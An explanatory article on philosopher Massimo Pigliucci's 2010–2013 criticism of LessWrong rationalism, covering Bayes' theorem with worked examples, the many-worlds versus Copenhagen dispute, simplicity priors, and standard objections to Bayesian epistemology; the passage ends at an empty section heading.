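# Massimo Pigliucci's criticism of LessWrong rationalism and its Bayesian epistemology

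## Who the two sides are and what Bayes' theorem says

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science and former evolutionary biologist, criticised the LessWrong community on his blog Rationally Speaking between 2010 and 2013. LessWrong is a community blog on human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded in 2009. The people around it call themselves rationalists, in a sense unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Many of them regard Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising beliefs as evidence comes in, as the core of good reasoning. Pigliucci accepted the theorem and had used Bayesian methods in his own research. He objected to the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from it, to a habit of presenting ordinary thinking as formal procedure, and to the community's ideas about superintelligent machines.

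Pigliucci grew up in Italy, became a professor of ecology and evolution at the University of Tennessee, and later moved to the City University of New York as a professor of philosophy. According to the interview *Massimo Pigliucci on philosophy clubs and the Community of Reason*, his public work began in 1997, when he heard that Tennessee politicians wanted creationism back in the schools and responded by campaigning for a "Darwin Day" there. A local skeptics' group then recruited him. The contributors' page of Rationally Speaking says the American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow for his research on how genes and environments interact and for defending evolutionary biology against pseudoscience. His books include *Denying Evolution* and *Nonsense on Stilts*, which is about how to tell science from bunk. When he came to LessWrong, he had already been working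 on the difference between science and pseudoscience for more than a decade.

Rationally Speaking started in 2000 as an internet column, became a blog in August 2005 and ended in March 2014 with post number 1,209. A podcast of the same name continued after the blog ended. In the farewell post, *So long, and thanks for all the fish*, Pigliucci (2014) admitted that the blog had occasionally been too sarcastic, and some of the harshness in what he wrote there about Yudkowsky reflects the blog's usual style.

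LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. In March 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong. An entry on this history on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives LessWrong's purpose as improving both epistemic rationality (roughly, having accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (reaching one's goals). Yudkowsky's posts formed "sequences", long series meant to be read in order, which caused trouble when Pigliucci started reading one in the middle. Activity on the site declined after about 2013 and recovered after a relaunch in late 2017. All of Pigliucci's known criticism concerns the early LessWrong, when Yudkowsky was still its leading voice.

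Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a role that mattered at least as much to Pigliucci. In 2010 the nonprofit was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence, with enormous consequences, good or bad. Yudkowsky has long expected them to be bad. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

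### Bayes' theorem

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before considering a piece of evidence E. The posterior, P(H|E), is its probability after considering E. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true.

The theorem takes one step to derive. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E) × P(H|E). It also equals P(H) × P(E|H). Set the two products equal, divide by P(E), and the result is:

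P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of the people who don't (the false positive rate). A random member of the population tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease?

The chance that a person who tests positive is ill is about 9%, though many people first guess somewhere near 90%. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 9%, or 891 people, also test positive. So 90 of the 981 positive results come from ill people, which is about 9%. The formula gives the same answer, (0.9 × 0.01) / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09.

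A second way of writing the theorem is easier to use in one's head, and it shows more clearly what the evidence does. It works with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(E|H) divided by P(E|not-H), is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the example, the prior odds of illness are 1:99. A positive result is ten times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one (90% against 9%), so the posterior odds are 10:99, which is again a probability of about 9%. The positive result is good evidence of illness, but the probability is still low because the disease is rare. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first test's, would multiply the odds by ten again, to 100:99, slightly better than even.

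Two special cases matter to the dispute. First, no evidence can change a prior of exactly zero or one. Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, pointed this out and remarked that anyone with such priors has entered "the realm of faith". Second, if two hypotheses make an observation equally probable, the likelihood ratio is one and the observation does not change the odds between them. Any preference for one of them then has to come from the priors, and the theorem contains no rule for choosing priors. In the disease example someone could count patients, but nobody can count universes in which a given theory of physics is true. Putting a prior on such a theory therefore requires some other method, and Yudkowsky thought there was a good one.

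Pigliucci explained the terms a bit loosely, describing posteriors as an estimate of how far the priors should go up or down. Strictly, the posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account, and the likelihood ratio determines how far the odds move. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, but it suggests he was writing quickly.

### Three things called "Bayesian"

The word "Bayesian" covers at least three things, and much of the disagreement depends on which of them a speaker has in mind.

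There is the theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. Neither Pigliucci nor Yudkowsky disputes it.

Bayesian statistical methods put prior probabilities on the unknown quantities in a model and compute posteriors from data. Pigliucci listed medical research, decision theory, the social sciences and the reconstruction of evolutionary trees among their uses. A researcher can use these methods for one problem and different methods for the next without holding any view about what rationality is.

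Bayesianism is the view that rational belief comes in degrees, that these degrees should obey the laws of probability, and that evidence should change them by Bayes' theorem. People can reject this philosophical position and still use Bayesian statistics every day. Pigliucci defined Bayesianism more narrowly, as a philosophy of science that takes the theorem as a model of how science works. He called himself "very sympathetic" to it in that form, but noted interesting objections to it as a complete account of science.

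LessWrong's interest in Bayesian epistemology extends beyond science. EA Forum's *Rationality community* puts it first among the interests of the people around the site, ahead of cognitive bias and existential risk. In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known contributors, wrote that some readers get a "Bayesian worldview" from the site. It seemed so obvious to him afterwards that he felt he must always have believed it.

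Yudkowsky used the word "Bayes" even more broadly. Ian Pollock, a reader of both blogs, explained in the comments under Pigliucci's 2010 post that Yudkowsky uses it as "a watchword for his entire view of rationality", and so had not literally meant that the theorem conflicts with science. Pollock was speaking for himself, but his reading seems right. One of the posts Pigliucci had criticised is titled "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?", which is a strange question to ask about an equation but makes sense if "Bayes" stands for a whole doctrine about how to weigh theories, including rules for setting priors. Pollock added that some of Pigliucci's confusion was Yudkowsky's fault for writing this way. That also seems right, because a philosopher of science will take "Bayes" in the philosopher's sense, which makes the title baffling.

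### How they met

The dispute between the two sides began with the singularity, and Bayes came up later. In October 2009 Pigliucci wrote a scathing post about a lecture by the philosopher David Chalmers at the City University's Graduate Center. Chalmers had argued that machines would soon reach human-level intelligence, then surpass it, then surpass it vastly, unless some "defeater" prevented this. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had not defined his terms, had extrapolated from growth in computing power without understanding what causes intelligence, and had left it to others to prove him wrong. The post mentions neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong.

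In 2010 Pigliucci and Yudkowsky talked on Bloggingheads, a site for video conversations between pairs of writers. They again discussed the singularity and, according to MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013), focused on the assumptions that determine whether one is plausible. By September Pigliucci was writing that his "baloney detector" went to deep orange whenever he heard the word "singularity", and that later encounters with the group had not improved his opinion.

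Meanwhile, Pigliucci's own blog was linking to posts by Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. Julia Galef, who co-hosted the podcast with Pigliucci, regularly posted lists of links there. *Julia's Picks* (2010), her list for 24 August, recommended Yudkowsky's post on whether people believe in God or merely believe that they believe. In the comments, she joked that she wanted to be a "Bayesian empirimancer", like a character in a web comic, when she grew up. Another of her lists led Pigliucci to Yudkowsky's posts on quantum mechanics, as he told a commenter who had complained that he'd read too few of them. He spent about an hour on three posts and published his reply on 24 September 2010.

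This was partly an argument inside one small circle. Pollock, who defended Yudkowsky in the comments that September, went on to write for Pigliucci's blog, Rationally Speaking. His entry on its contributors' page describes his approach as heavily influenced by "LessWrong-style rationalism" and by the blog itself, which he had read devotedly for years. Pigliucci still counted him among the blog's collaborators when he closed it. Pigliucci had also debated Yudkowsky over video, and he argued in public, for days at a time, with the rationalist sympathisers among his own contributors.

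### Which of his texts are about LessWrong

Pigliucci wrote a great deal against bad reasoning. Two of his posts are about Yudkowsky or LessWrong, but most of his criticism had other targets.

The September 2010 post names both and is the one about Bayes. It disputes Yudkowsky's argument that Bayesian reasoning and scientific practice lead to different conclusions about the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

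The other is Pigliucci's *LessWrong on morality and logic* (4 January 2013), which does not discuss Bayes. It opens with his most direct statement about the site. He was "not particularly sympathetic to that outlet", largely because he considered the singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience", and he had trouble taking a number of its other claims seriously. He then noted that two of his collaborators, whom he didn't name, were fans of LessWrong or deeply involved with it. Pollock and Galef are the obvious candidates.

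After that opening, he mostly agreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that moral claims are matters of logic "all the way down", and a LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, had answered that morality is not logical. Pigliucci thought that Yudkowsky "got it largely right" and that Dai's idea of logic was too narrow, because logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning as well as proof. His correction to Yudkowsky was that logic needs starting points. Logic alone cannot show that conscious life is better than a universe full of paperclips, he argued, so the premsise has to come from facts about what kind of animals humans are. Pollock replied that Yudkowsky probably accepted this already, and that the two men disagreed less than Pigliucci believed.

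The comments then turned to LessWrong's fondness for the word "algorithm". Pollock argued that any moral theory worth having must be expressible as a step-by-step procedure, and that trying to write the procedure down exposes gaps. For instance, "the greatest good for the greatest number" doesn't specify whether to maximise the average or the total. Pigliucci answered that "algorithm", defined that broadly, only means being clear, and that the word adds "a patina of pseudo-rigor". This tendency irked him in a number of LessWrong writings, and the complaint applies well beyond ethics. Pollock granted that spelling out a notion like human flourishing would be mind-bogglingly difficult, and called that a virtue of the approach. Pigliucci thanked him for summing up what was wrong with it, and said that some concepts are fuzzy by nature and that forcing them into formal terms gains little.

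Pollock's example about averages and totals shows that the exercise can find real holes. It doesn't refute Pigliucci's point that some things worth saying don't survive the exercise. Pollock ended by calling their dispute a minor disagreement about vocabulary.

Other texts are easy to confuse with these two. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (Pigliucci, 2011) criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. In August 2012 Pigliucci published a manifesto on the "community of reason", and Spingies (2012) responded in *Guest post* on the blog Why Evolution Is True. In the interview about philosophy clubs, Pigliucci explained that by this community he meant skeptics, atheists and secular humanists. He also accused its leading figures of anti-intellectualism towards philosophy, naming the physicist Lawrence Krauss and the writer Sam Harris. Applying the same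 charge to LessWrong would need separate evidence.

Almost no criticism of LessWrong by Pigliucci has turned up from after January 2013. He went on to run the web magazine Scientia Salon and then the blog Plato's Footnote. He now writes a newsletter, mainly about Greek and Roman practical philosophy, which Reletter lists as "Figs in Winter: a Community of Reason". No later piece naming LessWrong has turned up from any of the three. A passing remark in those archives is quite possible, but a sustained argument on the scale of the 2010 post would be harder to miss.

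## The 2010 dispute over Bayes, science and many-worlds

In May 2008, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky wrote the three posts that Pigliucci read. LessWrong's rerun of *If Many-Worlds Had Come First* gives its original date as 10 May. In the posts, Yudkowsky claimed that, given the same quantum experiments, a good scientist should wait for a decisive test, while a good Bayesian should already believe in many worlds.

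### Copenhagen and many-worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system, such as a particle, by a wavefunction. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation and usually covers several possible states at once, which physicists call a superposition. A measurement gives a single result, and the theory predicts only how often each result will turn up. Under the Born rule, that frequency is the squared size of the outcome's amplitude, the number the wavefunction assigns to it. In *Collapse Postulates*, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a photon with an amplitude of −i/3 for being absorbed. The square of its size is 1/9, so a count of 107 absorptions in 1,000 trials would fit the prediction well.

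Both camps use this recipe but disagree about what happens to the outcomes that nobody sees. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s, measurement collapses the wavefunction to one outcome, and the rest are gone. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, writes that this view describes experiments well but avoids explaining what a measurement is or how it triggers the collapse.

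Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. In this interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses. The observer joins the superposition and the wavefunction branches, and each branch contains a copy of the observer who sees one definite result. According to Gibney, its weak point is that it may not be able to explain why some outcomes are more likely than others. If every outcome happens, it is hard to say what a probability of 1/9 means.

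Yudkowsky often calls many-worlds "decoherence", which can confuse readers who know the term from physics. Physicists use it for the process by which contact with the surroundings stops the parts of a superposition from interfering with one another. People who believe in collapse also accept that this process occurs.

In their standard forms, the two interpretations predict the same experimental results. Philosophers call it underdetermination when more than one theory fits the same evidence equally well. Pigliucci favoured neither interpretation. He disliked the idea that a scientific theory should need interpreting at all, because it reminded him of interpretations of the Bible.

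### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the core of his argument in *The Dilemma*. He wrote that scientists inherit a rule that a new theory must make a new prediction that distinguishes it from the old one, and that experiment then decides between them. Many-worlds makes no such prediction relative to Copenhagen, so a physicist who declines to adopt it is following the rule. Yudkowsky blamed the rule for that refusal. He said explicitly that he meant the ideal that scientists aspire to, which their behaviour may not match.

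In *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable*, Yudkowsky argued that probability theory gives the collapse theory no advantage for being older. If many-worlds is untestable relative to collapse, then collapse is just as untestable relative to many-worlds. That leaves only the priors to choose by, and he gave the higher prior to the simpler theory. He thought this was clearly many-worlds, because if both theories were written as computer programs, the collapse theory would need extra lines for the collapse.

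Yudkowsky illustrated the fault in the rule with an invented history. In it, the physicists who discover the laws of electromagnetism believe that angels push charged particles around in accordance with those laws. Two centuries later, somebody suggests keeping the equations and dropping the angels, but the establishment refuses because the new theory makes no new predictions. Everyone agrees that physicists should reject a crank's proposal to add angels today. He argued that they should also discard angels that were in the theory from the start, which they can't do if they follow a rule that protects the older theory.

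Yudkowsky did see why science demands new predictions. Science began as a revolt against people who thought they could work out the universe from an armchair, and the demand stops anyone from adding angels to physics because the idea seems elegant. He still presented readers with a choice between "rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity", and by insanity he meant believing in a single world.

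The other two posts are fiction. In *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, a young man named Huve Erett tries to convince Biels Nohr of collapse, in a world where physicists have always believed in many worlds. Nohr objects that collapse would be the only law in physics that acts faster than light, and the only fundamental law that nobody can state precisely. Huve suggests that collapse happens at about 50 microns. When a student reports that someone has just verified superposition at 50 microns, Huve says it must happen at some other size. *The Failures of Eld Science* takes place in a future classroom where students try to explain how the physicists of our era missed many-worlds for thirty years. Their teacher answers that those physicists thought it acceptable to take thirty years to solve a problem.

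### Pigliucci's reconstruction

Pigliucci found no argument in any of this, so he supplied one, as his "most charitable interpretation", and then marked it step by step.

| Step he attributed to Yudkowsky | His verdict |
|---|---|
| (a) The order in which scientists arrive at theories matters. | Probably true in the short term, but it should not matter in the long term. |
| (b) Non-empirical grounds such as simplicity and beauty favour many-worlds. | Nobody has yet argued this in detail, doing so would be very difficult, and success would not settle the matter. |
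| (c) Step (b) agrees with Bayes' theorem. | A misunderstanding of Bayesianism, of science, or of both. |
| (d) Most scientists insist on settling theory choice empirically. | Trivially true, and most philosophers of science would agree with them. |
| (e) So most scientists follow a path that Bayesianism opposes. | False, because (c) is false. |
| (f) The non-empirical path is better, and science should change. | Fundamentally flawed, because science is a search for empirical confirmation or disconfirmation. |

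On (a) the two men hardly differ. As one commenter pointed out, Yudkowsky's complaint was that the order does matter and shouldn't.

Two of the other steps misdescribe him. Step (b) wrongly brings in beauty, since counting lines of code is meant to keep taste out of the decision. Step (f) is wrong that he prefers a non-empirical path to an empirical one, since he wanted simplicity to decide only between theories that the evidence cannot separate. A commenter called tonyf made much the same correction under the post, arguing that data are never enough to determine a single theory, so scientists always have to use something else as well.

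The argument depends mostly on (c). Pigliucci suspected that the dispute "can't be settled at all within a Bayesian framework", because the data do not change the priors. If someone starts with odds of 4:1 in favour of many-worlds and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds are still 4:1 afterwards. Pigliucci was right that this evidence doesn't settle the dispute. But that person still thinks many-worlds is 80% likely, while someone who started at 1:4 still thinks it is 20% likely, and the difference comes entirely from their priors. Bayesian reasoning can therefore support many-worlds, but only if there is some reason to start at 4:1 rather than 1:4.

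(The ratio isn't exactly 1 for every version of collapse. If a collapse theory gives a 10% chance that some experiment will catch the collapse happening, and the experiment finds nothing, the ratio is 1/0.9 in favour of many-worlds, and 4:1 becomes about 4.4:1. Huve's habit of moving the threshold is a way of avoiding even this small loss.)

### Three posts out of a long series

A commenter named Furcas told Pigliucci that he didn't have to read much Yudkowsky, but shouldn't complain that an argument was missing when Yudkowsky had made it over about thirty posts. Another, Alex, called the three posts random samples from long sequences and said that other posts argued step (b) in detail. Pigliucci answered that he wasn't going to read thirty posts, that a single post could at least have outlined the argument, and that one post's title had promised it.

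This is a fair complaint about the writing. Yudkowsky's (2017) contents page for the collected sequence, *Science and Rationality*, lists "The Failures of Eld Science" and "The Dilemma" as the first two of ten posts, and both depend on the long quantum series before them. A reader who arrives by a link can't easily know that. But Pigliucci also said that nobody had argued (b) in detail, when he had only seen that three posts didn't. "The Dilemma" contains more of an argument than he allowed. It outlines the contrast between the scientist's rule and the Bayesian's, as well as the test by lines of code, but includes no defence of the claim that simpler theories deserve higher priors.

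### Does simplicity change the prior?

That claim soon came up in the comments, where Pollock said he could invent five empirically indistinguishable rivals to any scientific theory, and that probability theory does not make them all equally probable. Pigliucci replied that the number of such rivals is infinite, that philosophers know the problem well as underdetermination, and that Bayes' theorem is about evidence. He wrote that a theory's simplicity "should not alter the priors in Bayes' equation".

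Pollock disagreed, arguing that a complex hypothesis joins simpler ones with "and", and that each addition can only lower the probability. For example, the hypothesis that humans evolved and that something inserted a soul into them must have a lower prior than the hypothesis that humans evolved.

Pigliucci called this a good point and said that he had been talking about posteriors. The correction doesn't help much, because anything that changes the prior also changes the posterior, and the two are equal when the likelihood ratio is 1. He could have said, correctly, that simplicity isn't evidence and so has no place in the likelihood ratio. Pigliucci added that if Yudkowsky only meant to prefer the simpler theory in advance, he didn't need Bayes for that and still had to show that many-worlds was the simpler one.

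He could also have challenged Pollock more strongly, because the rule Pollock used, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), proves less than it seems to. Let A be "human beings evolved" and B "something gave them souls", and let P(A) be 0.9. Under the rule, "A and B" can't be more probable than 0.9. But the rival to "A and B" is "A and not B", evolution without souls, and the two probabilities must add up to 0.9. The rule doesn't determine which is larger, since it allows "A and B" a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8.

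The dispute over quantum mechanics has the same structure. Let A be "Schrödinger's equation describes everything anyone has tested it on" and B be "on measurement, all branches but one vanish". Copenhagen is A and B. Many-worlds is A and not B, which is also a stronger claim than A alone. Yudkowsky knew this, and in *Decoherence is Simple*, one of the posts Pigliucci hadn't read, he warned that the rule usually can't be applied directly to hypotheses that exclude each other. Ranking them also takes a simplicity prior, under which adding a law to a theory lowers its probability but leaving one out does not.

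### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's version uses Kolmogorov complexity, which Pollock mentioned in his first comment and a later commenter explained. The Kolmogorov complexity of a theory is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces what the theory describes. Length in English is a poor measure, because "The woman down the street is a witch; she did it" is a short sentence, but a program that simulated a witch would be very long. Yudkowsky follows the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in giving a theory whose program is L bits long a prior of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the prior.

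On this measure, the number of worlds doesn't count against many-worlds. A program that tracks every branch needs an enormous amount of memory, but tracking them doesn't make the code for its laws any longer. Yudkowsky compared the objection to an earlier one against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, which was that it added too many stars. Copenhagen needs a collapse routine in addition to the code for Schrödinger's equation, which is all that many-worlds needs.

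On Solomonoff's scale, each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's prior. A commenter called miller, who leaned towards many-worlds, said that it was only a little simpler and so left him only a little convinced. But on Solomonoff's scale, a theory that is only a little simpler can have a prior about a thousand times higher.

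The scale also answers Pigliucci's remark that Yudkowsky didn't need Bayes. With this prior, one can calculate how much evidence a more complicated theory needs to become more probable than a simpler one, which a plain preference for simplicity doesn't allow. Suppose the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads takes ten bits more to state than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Four heads in a row are 16 times as probable if the coin always lands heads, but the odds of that hypothesis against the fair-coin one are still only 1:64. Twenty heads in a row are about a million times as probable, which raises the odds to about 1,000:1.

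For quantum mechanics, though, the ten bits are made up. Yudkowsky said that one *could* write the two programs and count, but he gave no count. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given task. Switching programming languages can also easily change a program's length by more than ten bits, so the program that is slightly shorter in one language may be longer in another. And comparing many-worlds with a single collapse rule is a little unfair to collapse. If there are 1,024 possible collapse rules, each ten bits longer than plain many-worlds, then each rule has a much lower prior probability than many-worlds, but collapse in general has the same one.

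### Why trust simplicity?

Yudkowsky gave two kinds of reason for the prior, one of which is a counting argument. A story with ten added yes-or-no details has to share probability with 1,023 other equally detailed stories. This explains why detailed stories are improbable, but not why the version with ten noes should be more probable than the version with ten yeses, which is the comparison that matters here.

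His other reason was experience. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a rule that penalises large universes would have done badly. Statisticians and AI researchers have also found that they can predict new data well using measures based on description length. Pigliucci drew the opposite lesson from experience. He said the history of physics is "littered with beautifully simple hypotheses that turned out to ...", and pointed readers to a book by the physicist Lee Smolin for examples.

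A commenter late in the thread compared this to citing smokers who live to old age. The comparison is partly right. A simplicity prior assigns higher probability to simpler theories, but some will still fail, just as a bettor who is right 80% of the time loses one bet in five. The failures do matter to how strong the prior should be, because someone who gives odds of 1,000:1 should almost never lose. Settling how strong it should be would require counting the simple theories that succeeded as well as those that failed, which neither side did.

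Even a good count would be hard to apply to this case. Physicists learned that those simple theories were wrong when their predictions failed. When two theories make the same predictions, nobody finds out which is right, so there are no results to count.

Another commenter came closest to giving an example. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions as Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory, in which light travels through an ether. By Yudkowsky's account of science, physicists should have kept Lorentz's theory because it came first. They adopted Einstein's because it was simpler. Most leading physicists had done so before experiments confirmed new predictions from general relativity, which grew out of special relativity.

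This example weakens both men's arguments. Yudkowsky can say, as the commenter allowed, that physicists failed to live up to the ideal of Science in this case. But if they ignore that ideal whenever the simpler theory is plain to see, Bayes conflicts mostly with a slogan about science rather than with how scientists work. That supports Pigliucci's rejection of step (e). The example also undercuts his verdicts on (d) and (f), because scientists successfully chose between empirically equal theories on grounds that he called extra-empirical.

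### Is many-worlds simpler?

Pigliucci took Occam's razor to mean that a theory should not introduce new hypotheticals unless the data require them. Yudkowsky could have agreed, because wave function collapse is a hypothetical and he thought the data didn't require it.

Tonyf wasn't sure that many-worlds could make the same predictions as the Copenhagen version without the collapse postulate. He agreed that if it did what its supporters say, it would be so much simpler that physicists could hardly reject it. But in Copenhagen, the collapse postulate yields definite results with the Born probabilities, which are the theory's predictions, and many-worlds has to get them some other way. He had seen no clear derivation and asked for a reference. Yudkowsky admitted the gap, and even Nohr, his spokesman in the dialogue, says that physicists don't know where the Born statistics come from. If many-worlds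 needs an extra postulate to get them, its program gets longer and the bits have to be counted again. This objection, which has nothing to do with the philosophy of science, seems better than any in Pigliucci's post.

Others have doubted the inference without rejecting the interpretation. In his blog post *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conceded that many-worlds does not violate Occam's razor and is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, provided the theory applies to the whole universe and no later discovery changes the picture. But he called the step from interference experiments to real worlds "brittle". A dissenting post on Yudkowsky's own site, LessWrong, titled *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, described all the available hypotheses as "unfinished muddles", too vague to compare cleanly on their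 merits.

### What physicists believe

A quantum physicist named Justin thanked Pigliucci for the post and asked whether anyone had data on which interpretation physicists hold. Pigliucci knew of none. A later poll by Maximilian Schlosshauer, Johannes Kofler and Anton Zeilinger, which Science News reported in *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*, gave many-worlds 18% of the vote. In 2025 the journal Nature ran a much larger survey. It e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. Gibney's article gives these shares for the leading answers:

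| Favoured interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the wavefunction represents only information) | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian (particles follow definite paths, guided by a wave) | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse (collapse happens without measurement) | 4% |

Pigliucci had called Copenhagen the apparent majority position, and Yudkowsky had written that many-worlds "may now be the majority viewpoint (or not)". In the table, Copenhagen has the most support but not a majority, and many-worlds is far short of one. The table also includes at least five interpretations, though the 2010 argument treated the question as a choice between two.

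The survey cannot show which interpretation is true, so it cannot test Yudkowsky's claim that most physicists are wrong, but it does bear on his explanation of why. Some critics of the Copenhagen interpretation told Nature, much as he had argued, that it became the default by historical accident. Only 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics chose it. But CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the answers down by career stage and found a diversity of views in every generation, so the explanation isn't simply that older physicists kept the view they learned first. Most physicists also hold their view less firmly than Yudkowsky held his. Only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct, and the others called it adequate or useful.

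They don't agree on what is simple, either. Décio Krause, a philosopher who answered the survey, defended Copenhagen as "the simplest we have". According to *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Gibney's article, 58% of respondents expected experimental results to help decide between the viable approaches. If they are right, the likelihood ratio will move away from 1, and the choice of prior will matter less.

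## Bayesian reasoning as a general method, and the charge of overconfidence

By 2011 Pigliucci had recommended Bayesian reasoning to scientists in *Nonsense on Stilts*, in a column for *Skeptical Inquirer* and on the podcast he hosted with Julia Galef. The blogger Jim Lippard (2011) lists these endorsements in *Skeptics and Bayesian epistemology*. He thought that several prominent skeptics were promoting Bayesian epistemology despite its serious unsolved problems. His other examples were Steven Novella and Kimball Atwood, who wanted medicine to weigh a treatment's prior plausibility as well as the results of randomised trials, and Richard Carrier, who applied Bayes' theorem to the historical claims of Christianity.

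Lippard's objections apply to LessWrong at least as much as to Pigliucci. Pigliucci recommended a way of updating beliefs, and in his 2010 post he referred readers to a book chapter on the objections to Bayesianism as a model of all science. Yudkowsky had used "Bayes" as the name for a whole view of rationality, and this broader claim is more open to the objections.

The one limit Pigliucci spelled out himself was that evidence can never change a prior of exactly zero or one. Few people hold priors that extreme, but less extreme priors can still be very slow to change. Someone who puts the odds against a hypothesis at a million to one needs about twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, to reach even odds. If the evidence comes in slowly, two people can both follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still disagree for a lifetime.

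### Objections to a complete theory of knowledge

Lippard first addressed where priors come from. People may base them on a hunch or on earlier evidence, or use 0.5 when they have nothing better, and the choice can change the conclusion. Stephen Unwin, for instance, used Bayes' theorem to argue for the existence of God, starting from a probability of 0.5. William Jefferys and York Dobyns debated at length what a Bayesian should conclude about psychic powers and never agreed.

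A prior of 0.5 depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, so it isn't as neutral as it looks. A person who lists "no god", "one god" and "several gods", and gives each the same probability, starts with a probability of 2/3 that there is at least one god. Bayesians usually answer that enough evidence will swamp the priors. That works for coins and drug trials, but it can't work where the likelihood ratio stays at one, as it did in the argument over many-worlds.

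Another objection is that evidence can itself be doubtful. Under the textbook rule, simple conditionalisation, a person who learns E treats E as certain from then on. (Lippard admitted that he had put this badly after a commenter took him to mean that P(E) in the formula is always 1, which would be nonsense.) Suppose a detective gives a suspect a 50% chance of guilt if the getaway car was green and 5% if it wasn't. A witness saw the car at dusk, which leaves the detective 80% sure that it was green. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey revised the rule so that the detective takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41, as the probability of guilt.

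The repair is sound, but the 80% still comes from the detective's own judgement. One can also treat the witness's statement as the evidence, since the detective certainly heard it. Ian Pollock gave similar advice about weather forecasts, saying that the listener has learned that somebody said there was a 20% chance of rain. The uncertainty is then about how reliable the speaker is.

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, identified a problem with how Bayesian reasoning treats evidence that is already known. Astronomers knew for decades before 1915 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if the drift (E) was already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(E|H) = 1, so Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H|E) = P(H), and the drift doesn't raise the probability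 of general relativity (H).

The same commenter said this isn't a problem. If two rival hypotheses each have a prior of 0.5, and one predicts E with certainty while the other rules it out, then P(E) is 0.5 and the formula works normally. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to someone who doesn't yet know E. To use it for Mercury, a physicist in 1915 would have to imagine never having heard of the drift and then judge how probable it would have seemed. People probably do reason roughly like this, and it is mostly harmless, but they aren't updating on anything they have just learned.

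Lippard also mentioned the arrival of new theories. In 1850, for example, nobody had a prior for general relativity. Updating redistributes probability among the hypotheses already listed. If their probabilities add up to 1, a new theory starts at zero and, by the rule Pigliucci cited, stays there. A careful Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something nobody has thought of" and give part of it to a new theory when one appears. But it is hard to say what evidence that catch-all hypothesis predicts, so there is no good way to update the reserve in the meantime. Solomonoff's scheme avoids this problem by giving every computable theory a prior in advance, but nobody can carry it out.

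The amount of computation is a problem even for ordinary beliefs. A full set of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions, allowing for every possible dependence among them, takes more than a billion numbers (2^30 − 1). Lippard compared this to act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce the greatest total good, which nobody can calculate on the spot. He thought that people's rationality shouldn't be judged by a method they can't carry out. He also complained that Bayesianism privileges classical logic. It requires every logical truth to have a probability of 1, so a student who is only 90% sure of a long, correct proof breaks the rules.

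Most of this was standard material in philosophy. Lippard referred readers to a textbook by Joseph Cruz and the epistemologist John L. Pollock (not the blogger Ian Pollock). In 2013 he added a link to a paper by Brandon Fitelson that defends Bayesian epistemology against some of John Pollock's criticisms. Philosophers hadn't settled the matter, which is a reason not to present Bayesianism to beginners as a finished theory.

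### Rough numbers and everyday use

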